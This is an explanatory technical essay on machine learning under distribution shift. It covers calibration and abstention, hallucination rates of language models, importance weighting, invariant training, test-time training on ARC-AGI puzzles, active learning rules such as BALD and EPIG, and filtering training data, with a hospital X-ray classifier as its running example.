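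On artificially corrupted photographs of faces, TrustMix reduced the median logarithmic loss, for which lower is better, from 8.36 to 1.57. Most of that gain seems to come from using distance at all, since a simpler method that used the same distance to widen the model's error bars reached 2.12. For a model trained to predict review scores on Amazon and then tested on Yelp reviews, TrustMix reached 1.47, the same as a combination of two older methods.

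The next table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides every logit by a single number.

| Correction, fitted on familiar images | Familiar images | Heavily corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.4 | 10.1 |
| TrustMix | 1.8 | 2.1 |

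Temperature scaling improved calibration on familiar images but made it much worse on corrupted ones, which a developer who checked only familiar images would have missed. But for a network trained on smaller photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced the calibration gap on corrupted images from 28.8 to 22.5 points, and TrustMix reduced it to 19.2. Even a 19-point gap is big enough to make a decision rule with a threshold of 0.75 unreliable.

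TrustMix is limited by how well its measure of distance tracks the model's error. The rank correlation between the two was 0.49 for the face photographs but 0.08 for predicting the engine power of ships. A network that cannot tell dogs from cats would also keep its own answer on dogs, because their features look familiar. The default fallback reflects the old data, so a hospital that knows its own rate of pneumonia should use that rate instead.

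### How often language models guess

Developers can train a language model to reply "I don't know", and leading models differ greatly in how often they do so. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a benchmark of factual questions, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The current version has 3,000 questions, which the firm keeps private, and models must answer them without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

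wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

Fully correct answers do not enter the formula, so the rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly.

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

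The share of a model's answers that are wrong depends on both this rate and how many questions the model gets right. Suppose one model answers 70% of questions correctly and has a rate of 59%, while another answers 40% correctly and has a rate of 11%. If neither gives partly right answers, the first is wrong on 17.7% of all questions and the second on 6.6%. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, the first model is better, with 0.52 points per question against 0.33. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the second is slightly better, with 0.20 against 0.17. The accuracies in this example are invented, but Artificial Analysis did find that GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in factual accuracy.

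The hallucination rate also doesn't separate reckless guesses from reasonable ones. A perfectly calibrated model with an 80% chance of being right on each of 100 questions should answer them all if a wrong answer loses 3 points. It would then get about 20 wrong and abstain on none, for a hallucination rate of 100%.

A score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones avoids this problem. The benchmark's own index does this on a scale from −100 to 100, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score in October, 54, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) uses a similar measure, called effective reliability. Both measures subtract as much for a wrong answer as they add for a right one, so they reward answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold is too low for a doctor, though it may be about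 right where mistakes matter little, as in a pub quiz.

In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two older open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each gave correct descriptions for 38.8% of the questions. Llama was wrong on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, and nearly all of the difference was due to Llama abstaining more often. Wrong answers made up 49% of the questions Llama failed to answer correctly, compared with 96% for Gemma. Models can also abstain too often. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half of the questions. The paper suggests that a model that abstains should at least tell users where they could find the answer.

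### Reweighting the old data

A classifier that sends most of its films to a radiologist saves little work, so at some point adapting it makes sense. The simplest way is to reuse the old labelled data in different proportions.

Let L(x) be the expected loss of a model on input x. Under covariate shift, L(x) is the same in both places, because the right answers have not changed. The average loss on the new data is then

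Σ p_new(x)·L(x) = Σ p_old(x)·[p_new(x)/p_old(x)]·L(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the old data in which each example is weighted by w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x). This is called importance weighting. Developers can use it to estimate how well a model will do in the new setting, or to train a new model.

In the section on testing, model A was 95% accurate on ordinary films and 60% on bedside films, while model B was 92% and 85% accurate. Model A had a slightly better average on the test set of 900 ordinary films and 100 bedside films. If half of the films at the new hospital come from the bedside, the weights are again 0.56 for ordinary films and 5 for bedside films. Model A's weighted accuracy is then 77.5% and model B's is 88.5%, so the hospital should choose B. It can make this comparison without labelling any of its own films.

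Weighting makes the estimate less certain because a few examples determine much of it. A standard formula for the effective number of examples is (Σw)²/Σw². Here it gives 360, so the 1,000 weighted films give about as precise an estimate as 360 unweighted ones. If the old data had only one bedside film in 1,000, that film would have a weight of 500 and determine half of the estimate, and the effective number of films would be 4.

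If the old data had no bedside films, the weight would be 0.5/0, which is undefined. The weighted average would leave out half of the new hospital's films, so it would not measure the model's performance on them. Young's example has the same problem, since no number of examples at x = 0 can determine the label at x = 1.

Nobody knows p_new or p_old for whole images, but a developer can estimate their ratio without new labels. The developer trains a second classifier to tell old films from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a film a probability d of being new, the film's weight is d/(1 − d), so a film with d = 0.8 has a weight of 4.

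This works poorly if the second classifier is too accurate. Zech and colleagues' network could almost always identify the hospital, so nearly every old film would get a weight close to zero. The developer can instead compute weights from a coarser description, such as the patient's age and the type of machine. That restores the overlap, but it assumes that nothing else about the films has changed in a way that matters.

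Importance weighting can also lose its effect in large networks, because a network that fits every training example almost perfectly has a loss close to zero however the examples are weighted. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weighting made a difference early in training but that the effect faded as training went on. Stopping early or penalising large parameters preserved more of the effect.

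### Training for features that hold everywhere

Importance weighting requires some data from the new setting, though the data can be unlabeled. Invariant training is meant to prepare a model for unseen settings. It uses training data from several groups, such as hospitals, and looks for features that predict the label the same way in all of them. A shortcut that works at one hospital but not another should fail this condition.

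Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known version in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. A network computes features, and a final classifier turns them into a prediction. Training minimises the error in every group plus a penalty that grows if adjusting the final classifier would reduce the error in any one group:

Σ_e [R_e(f) + λ·‖∇_v R_e(v·f)‖²], evaluated at v = 1

R_e is the average error in group e, and v is a number that scales the output of f. If the slope of R_e with respect to v is zero in every group, scaling the output differently would not reduce the error in any group. The number λ sets how much weight this condition gets.

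They tested the method on telling low handwritten digits from high ones. They made a quarter of the labels wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. They also coloured the digits so that colour matched the label 90% of the time in one training group and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test. Ordinary training relied on colour and was 17% accurate in the test, while invariant training reached 67%.

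The advantage largely disappeared on more realistic data. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared invariant training and many other methods with ordinary training on seven datasets. They gave every method the same network and the same effort in choosing its settings. On average, no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point, so some of the gains in earlier papers probably came from weak baselines or from settings chosen using the test group. Koh and colleagues also found, in *WILDS*, that methods designed for shifts mostly failed to beat ordinary training.

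One reason the method might help so little is that a network that fits every training example almost perfectly also satisfies the penalty, even if it uses a shortcut. There may also be too few training groups to expose the shortcuts. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that in a simple linear setting the method can fail unless there are more groups than misleading features. For example, comparing films from two hospitals can show that the look of one scanner is an unreliable clue, but films differ between hospitals in many other ways.

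The effect of dropping a feature also depends on the dataset. Miller and colleagues found that, in many cases, models that do better on familiar data also do better on shifted data. In those cases, dropping a feature that helps on familiar data will often hurt performance on both. The coloured digits are an extreme case of the opposite, because the colour clue reverses in the test.

Later improvements have often come from methods other than invariant training. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, averaged the network's parameters over a stretch of training and gained 1.6 percentage points over the best earlier method across five datasets. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that networks that rely on a shortcut have often learned the better features too. Retraining only the last layer, on a small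 set of examples in which the shortcut doesn't work, matched more elaborate methods. This is more encouraging for a hospital than the record of invariant training, but the hospital would need examples of that kind.

### Test-time training

Test-time training changes the model's parameters for each case just before it answers. Its most visible successes have been on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles devised by the researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid and must get every cell right. Each rule is new, so a solver cannot rely on having met it in training. People find the puzzles fairly easy. Two people who tried the private puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

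In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), Nguyen and Trinh describe how the ARChitects team used the method in the 2024 contest and how NVIDIA's team, NVARC, used it in 2025. The second step below comes from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), in which Akyürek and colleagues used a similar method.

1. Before the contest, the developers train a language model to write out answer grids as text. They use public puzzles and large numbers of artificial ones.
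2. When a new puzzle arrives, the system turns its solved pairs into practice questions. If there are four pairs, it can show the model three and ask for the fourth, whose answer it already has. Doing this for each pair gives four questions.
3. The system makes more questions by rotating and reflecting the grids and swapping their colours. The eight rotations and reflections alone turn four questions into 32.
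4. It trains the model briefly on these questions. To save time and memory, it leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small correction to them. For a matrix of 2,560 by 2,560 numbers, the correction can be the product of a 2,560 by 256 matrix and a 256 by 2,560 one, which has a fifth as many numbers to learn.
5. The adapted model proposes answers for the new grid. The ARChitects' system searched through the likely ones and ranked them by how probable they remained when it rotated or reflected the puzzle.
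6. The system submits its best two answers, discards the correction and starts the next puzzle from the original model.

This gives the model data from exactly the distribution it needs, because the practice questions follow the puzzle's own rule. But there are very few of them, so a model could still learn a rule that fits them all and fails on the new grid. The computation also has to be repeated for every puzzle. Entrants in the contest for the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, get 12 hours on four graphics processors for 240 hidden puzzles, which is 12 minutes of one processor's time per puzzle.

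Akyürek and colleagues compared the same models with and without test-time training and found that it improved accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 by up to six times. The contest results isolate its effect less well because the entries also differed in their models, artificial puzzles and search methods.

| Contest | Puzzles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | The ARChitects scored 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC scored 24.03% |
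| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Four teams passed 85%; the best scored 91.25% |

Scores fell between 2024 and 2025 because the puzzles were harder. NVARC won with a 4-billion-parameter model, which NVIDIA says did better than far larger and more expensive ones. ARC Prize, which runs the contest, put the cost at $0.20 per puzzle.

ARC Prize announced on December 4 that Yi-Chia Chen had won the 2026 contest. She competed with the Fields Model Initiative, a non-profit project in Vienna. According to the project's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, her system used open-source AI and had no internet access. The target of 85% had stood since the contest began in 2024. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and "test-time adaptation". The latter term also covers systems that search for an answer to each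 puzzle without changing any parameters, so the jump from 24% to 91% is not evidence for test-time training in particular.

Searching can work very well on the same hardware. Nguyen and Trinh improved NVARC's model and, with test-time training, reached an average of 33.06% on a hidden set of 120 puzzles. They then tried Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a reasoning model with 125 billion parameters, of which it uses 6 billion at a time. This model did not train on the puzzles it was solving, but it had a tool that ran its candidate programs on the solved pairs to check whether they gave the right grids. It scored 56.67%. The two models differ in size and general ability, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods, but it shows that a system can use the solved pairs to check its answers as well as to train on them. General-purpose models have also caught up outside the contest's limits on computing.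 Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 scored over 90% on both versions of the benchmark.

A chest X-ray is a harder case for test-time training because it does not come with solved examples. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020) removed the need for such examples when classifying photographs. They trained a network both to name the object in a photograph and to work out how far the photograph had been rotated. Given a new photograph, the system rotated it, trained briefly on the rotation task and then named the object. The new photograph needed no label, because the system knew how far it had rotated it. But this method helps only if getting better at the rotation task also improves the features that identify the object, and there is little reason to expect that for X-rays of a new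 disease.

Another approach trains the model to be more confident on the new inputs. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2021) adjusts a few of a network's parameters to reduce the entropy of its predictions. This can sharpen the boundaries between classes if most predictions are right. But if the model gives a wrong answer with 60% confidence, the same update may raise that confidence to 90%, past the threshold for answering. After the update, the hospital therefore needs to recheck any abstention threshold it set for the original model, which requires labelled films from the new setting.

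## Choosing which examples to have labelled

A hospital needs its own labelled films to recheck an abstention threshold, and often to retrain its classifier. It may have 100,000 unlabelled films, but its radiologists may only have time to label 300. In active learning, a program chooses which 300 they label. Labelling is the main cost here, whereas text for training a language model usually needs no labels.

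The program works in a loop:

1. Train the classifier on the films labelled so far.
2. Score each film in the candidate pool with a selection rule.
3. Send the film with the highest score to a radiologist.
4. Add the new label to the training data and return to step 1.
5. Stop when the budget runs out or the next label is no longer worth its cost.

The simplest selection rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the film for which the classifier's prediction is least certain. One common version picks the film with the smallest margin, the gap between the two highest class probabilities.

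### How much a well-chosen label can save

Suppose 1,000 X-ray films are sorted by the size of a shadow, and every film past some unknown point shows pneumonia. That point has 1,001 possible positions. Labelling the middle film rules out about half of them, and labelling the middle film of those still in question rules out about half of the rest. Repeating this for 10 labels is enough to find the point, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which is more than 1,001.

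If the hospital labels films at random, it finds the exact threshold only once it has labelled the two films on either side of it. That takes 667 labels on average, and more than 900 about one time in five. The difference between random labelling and halving is smaller if an approximate answer will do. Seven labels chosen by halving leave about eight possible positions for the threshold, and random labelling needs a little over 200 labels to narrow it down as far.

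Halving works because one label settles the labels of many other films. Suppose instead that exactly one of the 1,000 films shows a rare condition and nothing indicates which. Each negative answer rules out only one film, so finding the right one takes about 500 labels on average, whatever the order. The first label gives 0.011 bits of information, compared with 1 bit when halving. Most real problems fall between these two cases, and active learning helps to the extent that the classifier can infer some labels from others.

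### Three aims, and what each one values

Which examples are most useful to label depends on what the labels are for. MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, distinguished three aims: to learn the model's parameters, to learn its output in a region of interest, and to learn which of several models is right.

The line and the parabola from earlier illustrate the third aim. They agree at x = 0 and x = 1, so another measurement at either point cannot distinguish them, but one reasonably precise measurement at x = 3 would.

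The first aim leads to a rule called BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. A Bayesian model keeps many plausible settings of its parameters θ, weighted by how well they fit the data so far. BALD scores a film x by how much its label y is expected to reduce the entropy of θ. This is the mutual information between the two, and since mutual information is symmetric, it can be written in either direction:

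BALD(x) = H(θ) − E_y[H(θ|x, y)] = H(y|x) − E_θ[H(y|x, θ)]

The second form is much easier to compute because it needs only predictions. It takes the entropy of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose two equally plausible networks give a chest X-ray 90% and 10% chances of showing pneumonia. The average is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each network's prediction has an entropy of 0.47, so BALD is 0.53. If both networks give another X-ray a 50% chance, BALD is 0. Uncertainty sampling would treat the two X-rays alike, even though the networks disagree only about the first.

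The second aim leads to the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. It scores a film by how much its label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the label y\* of a target film x\*, averaged over the films on which the classifier will be used:

EPIG(x) = E_x\*[H(y\*|x\*) − E_y[H(y\*|x\*, x, y)]] = E_x\*[I(y; y\*|x, x\*)]

The program computes this by running both films through each plausible network and checking whether their labels tend to go together. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal, 2021) traces both rules to MacKay, who called them the total information gain and the mean marginal information gain.

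### Where the two rules disagree

Suppose a hospital will use its classifier only on adults. The classifier assigns a 50% probability to the radiologists counting a certain faint shadow as pneumonia in infants and, independently, a 50% probability to their counting it as pneumonia in adults. Every film the hospital will use it on shows this shadow in an adult, so the correct label depends on how the radiologists treat the shadow in adults.

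Candidate 1 is a clear film of an infant, and its label would settle the infant convention. Candidate 2 is a film of an adult with the shadow partly hidden, so its label matches the adult convention 90% of the time. Candidate 3 is so blurred that its label is arbitrary.

| Candidate | Uncertainty about its label | BALD | EPIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: infant, clear | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 2: adult, partly hidden | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
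| 3: blurred | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Uncertainty sampling cannot choose between the three films. BALD picks the infant film, which is useless for the hospital's purpose. EPIG picks the partly hidden adult film. Its label would move the classifier from 50% to 90% confidence about the adult convention, which reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47 bits.

EPIG can never exceed BALD. Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth (2024), in *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning*, prove this with the chain rule for mutual information. A film's label is connected to the target label only through the parameters, so for a given target film

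I(y; θ) = I(y; y\*) + I(y; θ|y\*)

The last term is the information about the parameters that is irrelevant to the target label. It is 1 bit for the infant film and 0 bits for the partly hidden adult film.

The amount of irrelevant information can grow without limit. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model must learn an unknown curve between x = 0 and x = 1 from noisy measurements. Measurements at x = 100, 200 and so on up to 10,000 would each give half a bit of information about the curve as a whole. All 100 together would give 50 bits, but almost none of that information would be about the curve between 0 and 1.

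EPIG also depends on a choice of loss. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (Hu and Mussmann, 2025) shows that picking the film with the highest EPIG minimises the expected logarithmic loss on the target films after one more label. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) uses a single formula to derive BALD, EPIG and an older rule based on the variance of predictions, by varying the loss and the quantity of interest.

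MacKay pointed out that measuring the value of data in bits makes it possible to choose data without knowing what decisions it will serve. But a hospital usually does know the decisions, and a label can provide information without changing any of them. Suppose a label would move the probability of pneumonia on a target film from 50% to either 30% or 70%. The label is worth 0.12 bits, but if the system answers only when it is more than 75% confident, the film goes to a radiologist with or without the label.

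### Experiments with EPIG

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues first tested the rules on an artificial problem with two classes and two measurements per example. Each run started with four labelled examples and stopped at 50. With a pool of 100,000 candidates, BALD did far worse over 100 runs than choosing examples at random, while EPIG did well. BALD also got worse as the pool grew, even though the new candidates came from the same distribution. Its score rises with distance from the labelled examples, and a larger pool contains more extreme examples for it to pick.

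They then used images of handwritten digits. In the hardest version, the task was to tell 1s from 7s, but the pool held 4,000 images of each of the ten digits, so 80% of it was irrelevant. With 300 labels, EPIG beat both BALD and random labelling, and its lead over BALD was larger than when all ten digits mattered. It kept most of this advantage when its target images came from the full pool, perhaps because an average over the whole pool still gives little weight to the oddest images. On three smaller datasets, with two kinds of model, EPIG beat or matched BALD.

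Active learning had a mixed record against random labelling by 2024, according to the review in *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning*, so these results do not show that it is better in general. Many studies had found gains. But at least four studies that tested several selection rules on several image datasets found that no rule reliably beat random labelling once the models had also learned from unlabelled images. A study of text classification with a pretrained model also found no gain.

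Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest two reasons. Researchers often used carefully curated pools, in which a random image is already a good choice, and most tests of Bayesian methods used BALD. In their own experiments, Bickford Smith and colleagues first trained an encoder, a network that turns images into features, on unlabelled images. They then kept the encoder fixed and used active learning only for a small classifier on top. BALD was sometimes no better than random labelling, while EPIG gave a reliable improvement, including on ImageNet photographs sorted into 11 broad categories. Fixing the encoder also cut the time for one round of the loop on a set of small photographs from 42 minutes to 29 seconds.

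A fixed encoder can also make it harder to choose useful examples. In *Active Learning with Task-Driven Representations for Messy Pools*, Ashouritaklimi and Rainforth (2025) trained encoders on pools with progressively fewer images of the relevant classes. EPIG's accuracy fell, even though the pool it chose from stayed balanced. The encoders had learned mostly about irrelevant differences, so their representations were a poor guide to which images resembled the targets. Periodically updating the encoder with the labels collected so far improved the results. They recommend collecting at least about 25 new labels between updates, since the selection rule assumes that only the small classifier will change.

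### The 2026 test on tables

*When, Where, How* (Frey, 2026) adapts EPIG to tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables. Given some labelled rows of a new table, these models predict the labels of other rows without changing their parameters.

This makes EPIG simpler to compute. Frey's version, called EPIC, adds a candidate row to the labelled rows, trying each possible label in turn, and measures how the predictions for up to 256 target rows change. It does this for at most 64 shortlisted candidates per round.

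The tests used 20 datasets, with ten runs on each. Each run allowed 100 labels, or half the pool on the smallest datasets. Frey measured performance with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement with the true labels and 1 for perfect agreement. Once all the allowed labels had been used, the average κ was 0.536 for random selection, 0.563 for uncertainty sampling by margin and 0.578 for EPIC. EPIC beat random selection on 16 datasets, tied on two and lost on two. It typically needed 63% of the labels to match the final performance of random selection.

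That saving is useful, but far smaller than the one in the halving example, where 10 labels achieved as much as 667. Labelling the entire pool gave a κ of 0.661, so EPIC closed about a third of the gap between random labelling and complete labelling. It beat uncertainty sampling by only 0.015, which is weak evidence of a difference given how many rules Frey compared.

EPIC also used the test rows, without their labels, while random labelling and uncertainty sampling did not. Frey included a control that picks test rows at random and labels the most similar rows in the pool. It scored about 0.556, so knowing the test rows accounted for roughly half of EPIC's gain over random labelling. Another simple rule finds the test rows on which the model is least certain and labels the pool rows most similar to them. It reached 0.570 and took about an eighth of the computing time.

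The best rule changed as more rows were labelled. The next table covers the eight datasets with the largest pools and gives each rule's κ as a percentage of the κ reached with every row labelled. The hybrid rule picks a varied set of rows from the more uncertain half of the pool.

| Rule | 1% of pool labelled | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 55.7% | 72.5% | 78.9% |
| Hybrid | 60.4% | 76.0% | 82.0% |
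| EPIC | 50.9% | 80.3% | 87.0% |

With 1% of the pool labelled (about 14 to 70 rows), EPIC and uncertainty sampling (51.2%) both did worse than random labelling. Both rely on the model's predictions, which are poor when it has been trained on so few labels. Choosing varied examples depends less on those predictions. On the datasets with the full budget of 100 labels, EPIC overtook the hybrid rule after about 60 labels. Starting with varied examples and switching to EPIC later would be a natural plan, but Frey did not test it.

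Frey tested a stopping rule based on EPIC's estimates. The highest expected gain in a round fell about fiftyfold as the budget was used up, so labelling could stop once the gain dropped below a set threshold. At one threshold, runs used 57% of the budget on average and reached a κ of 0.526, the same as if every run had stopped at 57%. At other thresholds, the rule raised κ by at most 0.010 compared with a fixed budget, so for now using one seems nearly as good.

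The examples EPIC chose were also useful for training other models. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, reached a κ of 0.530 when trained on EPIC's choices, compared with 0.498 on examples selected by its own margins and 0.487 on random ones. This matters because a hospital may keep using the same labelled films long after it replaces its classifier.

### When the model is wrong

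MacKay warned that all three of his criteria assume that one of the models under consideration is correct, and that this might prove to be their main weakness. The halving example shows how this assumption can lead to errors. Suppose that films 300 to 900 show pneumonia, while films beyond 900 have a large shadow for some harmless reason. Halving labels film 500 first and gets a positive answer, so it treats every later film as positive and labels none of them. It finds the threshold at 300 and ends with no remaining uncertainty about a rule that is wrong for a tenth of the films. Thirty random labels would have a 96% chance of including at least one film beyond 900.

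The mistake keeps the program from collecting the data that would reveal it, so spending part of the budget on films chosen at random is an inexpensive safeguard. It also gives some protection against the opposite problem, in which a rule selects too many outliers, such as damaged or mislabelled films.

Even a model that could represent the right answer may misjudge its own uncertainty. BALD and EPIG use the model to simulate the labels a radiologist might give. They also assume that the model will update on the new label exactly as Bayes' rule requires. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* notes that this may not match the real update. Large networks can only approximate the Bayesian update. Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth trained networks on 10 images of handwritten digits and then on 10,000. With 10 images, three standard approximations classed much of the uncertainty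 as irreducible, but most of it disappeared with more data. A selection rule that relies on such estimates will undervalue many of the images most worth labelling.

### Fallible, costly and busy labellers

Halving also relies on every label being right. If each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all ten will be right only 35% of the time, and one early mistake permanently sends the search to the wrong half. Asking three radiologists about each film and taking the majority raises the chance of success to about 75% and takes up to 30 labels. Asking five raises it to about 92% and takes up to 50. That is still far fewer labels than random labelling needs, but it works only if the errors are independent. Asking more radiologists does not help if they all misread a film for the same reason.

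Real labelling errors are also not spread evenly. Uncertainty sampling picks borderline films, which are often the hardest for radiologists too, so their labels may be less reliable than those for randomly chosen films.

When some labels take longer to get than others, the program can compare how much information each gives per minute. Suppose a radiologist's reading of an X-ray takes 2 minutes and is 90% reliable on a question with even odds, while a CT scan takes 30 minutes and settles the question. The reading gives 0.53 bits, or 0.27 bits a minute, and the scan gives 1 bit, or 0.03 bits a minute. A second independent reading adds only 0.21 bits to the first, but at 0.11 bits a minute it still gives information faster than the scan. Quick readings are therefore the better choice as long as there are other X-rays to ask about. If one X-ray matters a lot, the scan may be the only way to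 be sure.

Radiologists would also rather read 50 films in one sitting than wait for a program to retrain after each. Choosing the 50 highest-scoring films is wasteful, because two nearly identical films can both score highly even though the second adds little once the first is labelled. Hu and Mussmann's method fills the batch one film at a time. It first draws several plausible sets of labels for the pool from the model's own predictions and makes a copy of the model for each set. After each pick, it updates every copy with that film's label from the copy's own set, then picks the next film by its average EPIG across the copies. The radiologists then label the whole batch, and their labels replace the guessed ones.

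In tests on 11 datasets of tables, text and images, this method did better than other Bayesian methods for choosing batches and a set of simpler rules. The computation it needs grows with the size of the batch and the number of label sets. Hu and Mussmann note that earlier comparisons had often found plain uncertainty sampling at least as good as the more principled Bayesian methods, and they attribute this partly to the difficulty of choosing batches.

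### Estimates from chosen examples

A sample chosen for its usefulness does not represent the pool it came from. Suppose a classifier misreads 40% of 100 hard X-rays and 5% of 900 easy ones, so its overall error rate is 8.5%. If an active learner picks 50 hard X-rays and 50 easy ones, the error rate in the sample is 22.5%. A hospital that used this sample to set the threshold at which the classifier abstains would send far too many cases to its radiologists.

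If the hospital knows how likely each film was to be picked, it can correct the estimate with importance weights, as in the earlier example of bedside films. Here each hard film gets a weight of 0.2 and each easy film 1.8, so the weighted error rate is

0.5 × 0.2 × 40% + 0.5 × 1.8 × 5% = 8.5%

The probabilities usually change with every pick, because labelled films leave the pool and the scores are updated. The same idea works one step at a time. At each step, we can divide the new film's result (1 for an error, 0 otherwise) by the probability of picking it, then add the number of errors among the films already labelled. On average this sum equals the total number of errors in the original pool, so dividing it by the size of that pool gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. Averaging the estimates from all the steps gives a steadier estimate.

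The correction requires every remaining film to have some chance of selection. A rule that always takes the highest score gives all the others a probability of zero, and no weighting can make up for their absence. The program can instead pick films at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores. The classifier must also not have trained on the films used to test it. Setting aside a random test sample at the start is often simpler. With a sample of 300 films, the hospital could estimate an error rate of 8.5% to within about 3 percentage points.

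It is less clear whether to correct the training data in the same way. Kirsch and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis in which Sebastian Farquhar and others found that much of active learning's practical success comes from this bias, which tends to favour models that generalise better. Weighting the chosen films to match the pool's proportions could therefore improve a hospital's estimate of its error rate but make its classifier worse.

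## Choosing training data for a target task from a large collection

Computing power is the main constraint when developers choose text for training a language model, because there is far more text than most of them can train on. The candidate pool may hold millions of questions with model answers, or trillions of words from the web. A selection program has to find the part that would help with a particular task while using very little computation on each document.

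### Stating the purpose

Suppose the hospital wants a language model that drafts X-ray reports. The model's developers can specify this task to a program that selects training data by giving it sample inputs, a score to improve, or a written description.

Given sample inputs, such as 200 past reports, the program looks for similar text, but the samples don't show which similarities matter. In an example from *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), the sample was a Bengali question with a passage containing the answer. Two methods, one matching words and the other comparing a model's internal representations, chose Bengali text for other tasks, such as detecting hate speech. The paper's gradient-based method, also called LESS, chose an English question and passage that required the same kind of reasoning.

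A validation score, such as the share of draft reports that a radiologist accepts, is closer to what the hospital wants. But it may not measure everything the hospital cares about, and if there are several tasks, someone has to decide how much each counts. Programs often use the model's loss on a few examples in place of the real score, and the two can disagree. For each of several selection methods, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, trained a model on the 500 examples the method placed closest to the target. Training on examples chosen by a small text-embedding model gave a much higher loss on the sample questions than training on those chosen using gradients, but better test results on four of five tasks.

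Developers can also describe the data they want in words, without supplying examples. The developers of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text, had a language model grade some documents for educational value, then trained a classifier that takes less compute to score the rest. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri et al., 2026) reports that this filtering raised scores by 12% on MMLU and 24% on ARC, a set of school science questions. But "educational" doesn't specify for whom. A grader may score a clear lesson on the lungs above a terse radiology report, even when a hospital needs the report to train its model.

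Some programs select data without a separate target. *Data Agent* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly picks the training examples on which the model currently has a high loss or is unsure. It halved the resources needed for training on ImageNet without reducing accuracy. This approach makes sense for a curated dataset in which nearly every example is relevant. In a mixed pool, it may pick irrelevant documents, because they can be as hard to predict as useful ones.

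### Quality classifiers and perplexity

The most common filter for web text is a quality classifier. It works in four steps:

1. Developers collect a small set of documents that they consider good, such as encyclopedia articles.
2. A small text model turns each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
3. A classifier learns to tell the good set from ordinary documents in the pool.
4. The program scores the pool and keeps the top fraction, such as 10%.

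If the classifier is as accurate as possible, and trained on equal numbers from each set, its score is

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_pool(x))

The score depends on how much more common a kind of document is in the good set than in the pool. Suppose lecture notes make up 10% of the good set and 0.1% of the pool, while news makes up 50% of the good set and 10% of the pool. Lecture notes score 0.99 and news scores 0.83. A strict cut-off would keep the lecture notes and discard the news, even though news is half of the good set.

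Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, found this effect in practice. They trained small language models on web text filtered with several good sets. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' answers to school science questions. With some good sets, though, models trained on the more strictly filtered text were worse at predicting text from the good set itself than models trained on unfiltered text. The filter had helped mainly by removing poor documents, so it is a reasonable way to clean a pool but a bad way to select text that matches the good set. When the good set was mathematical web pages, very strict filtering also lowered accuracy on the science questions, probably because the remaining text was too specialised.

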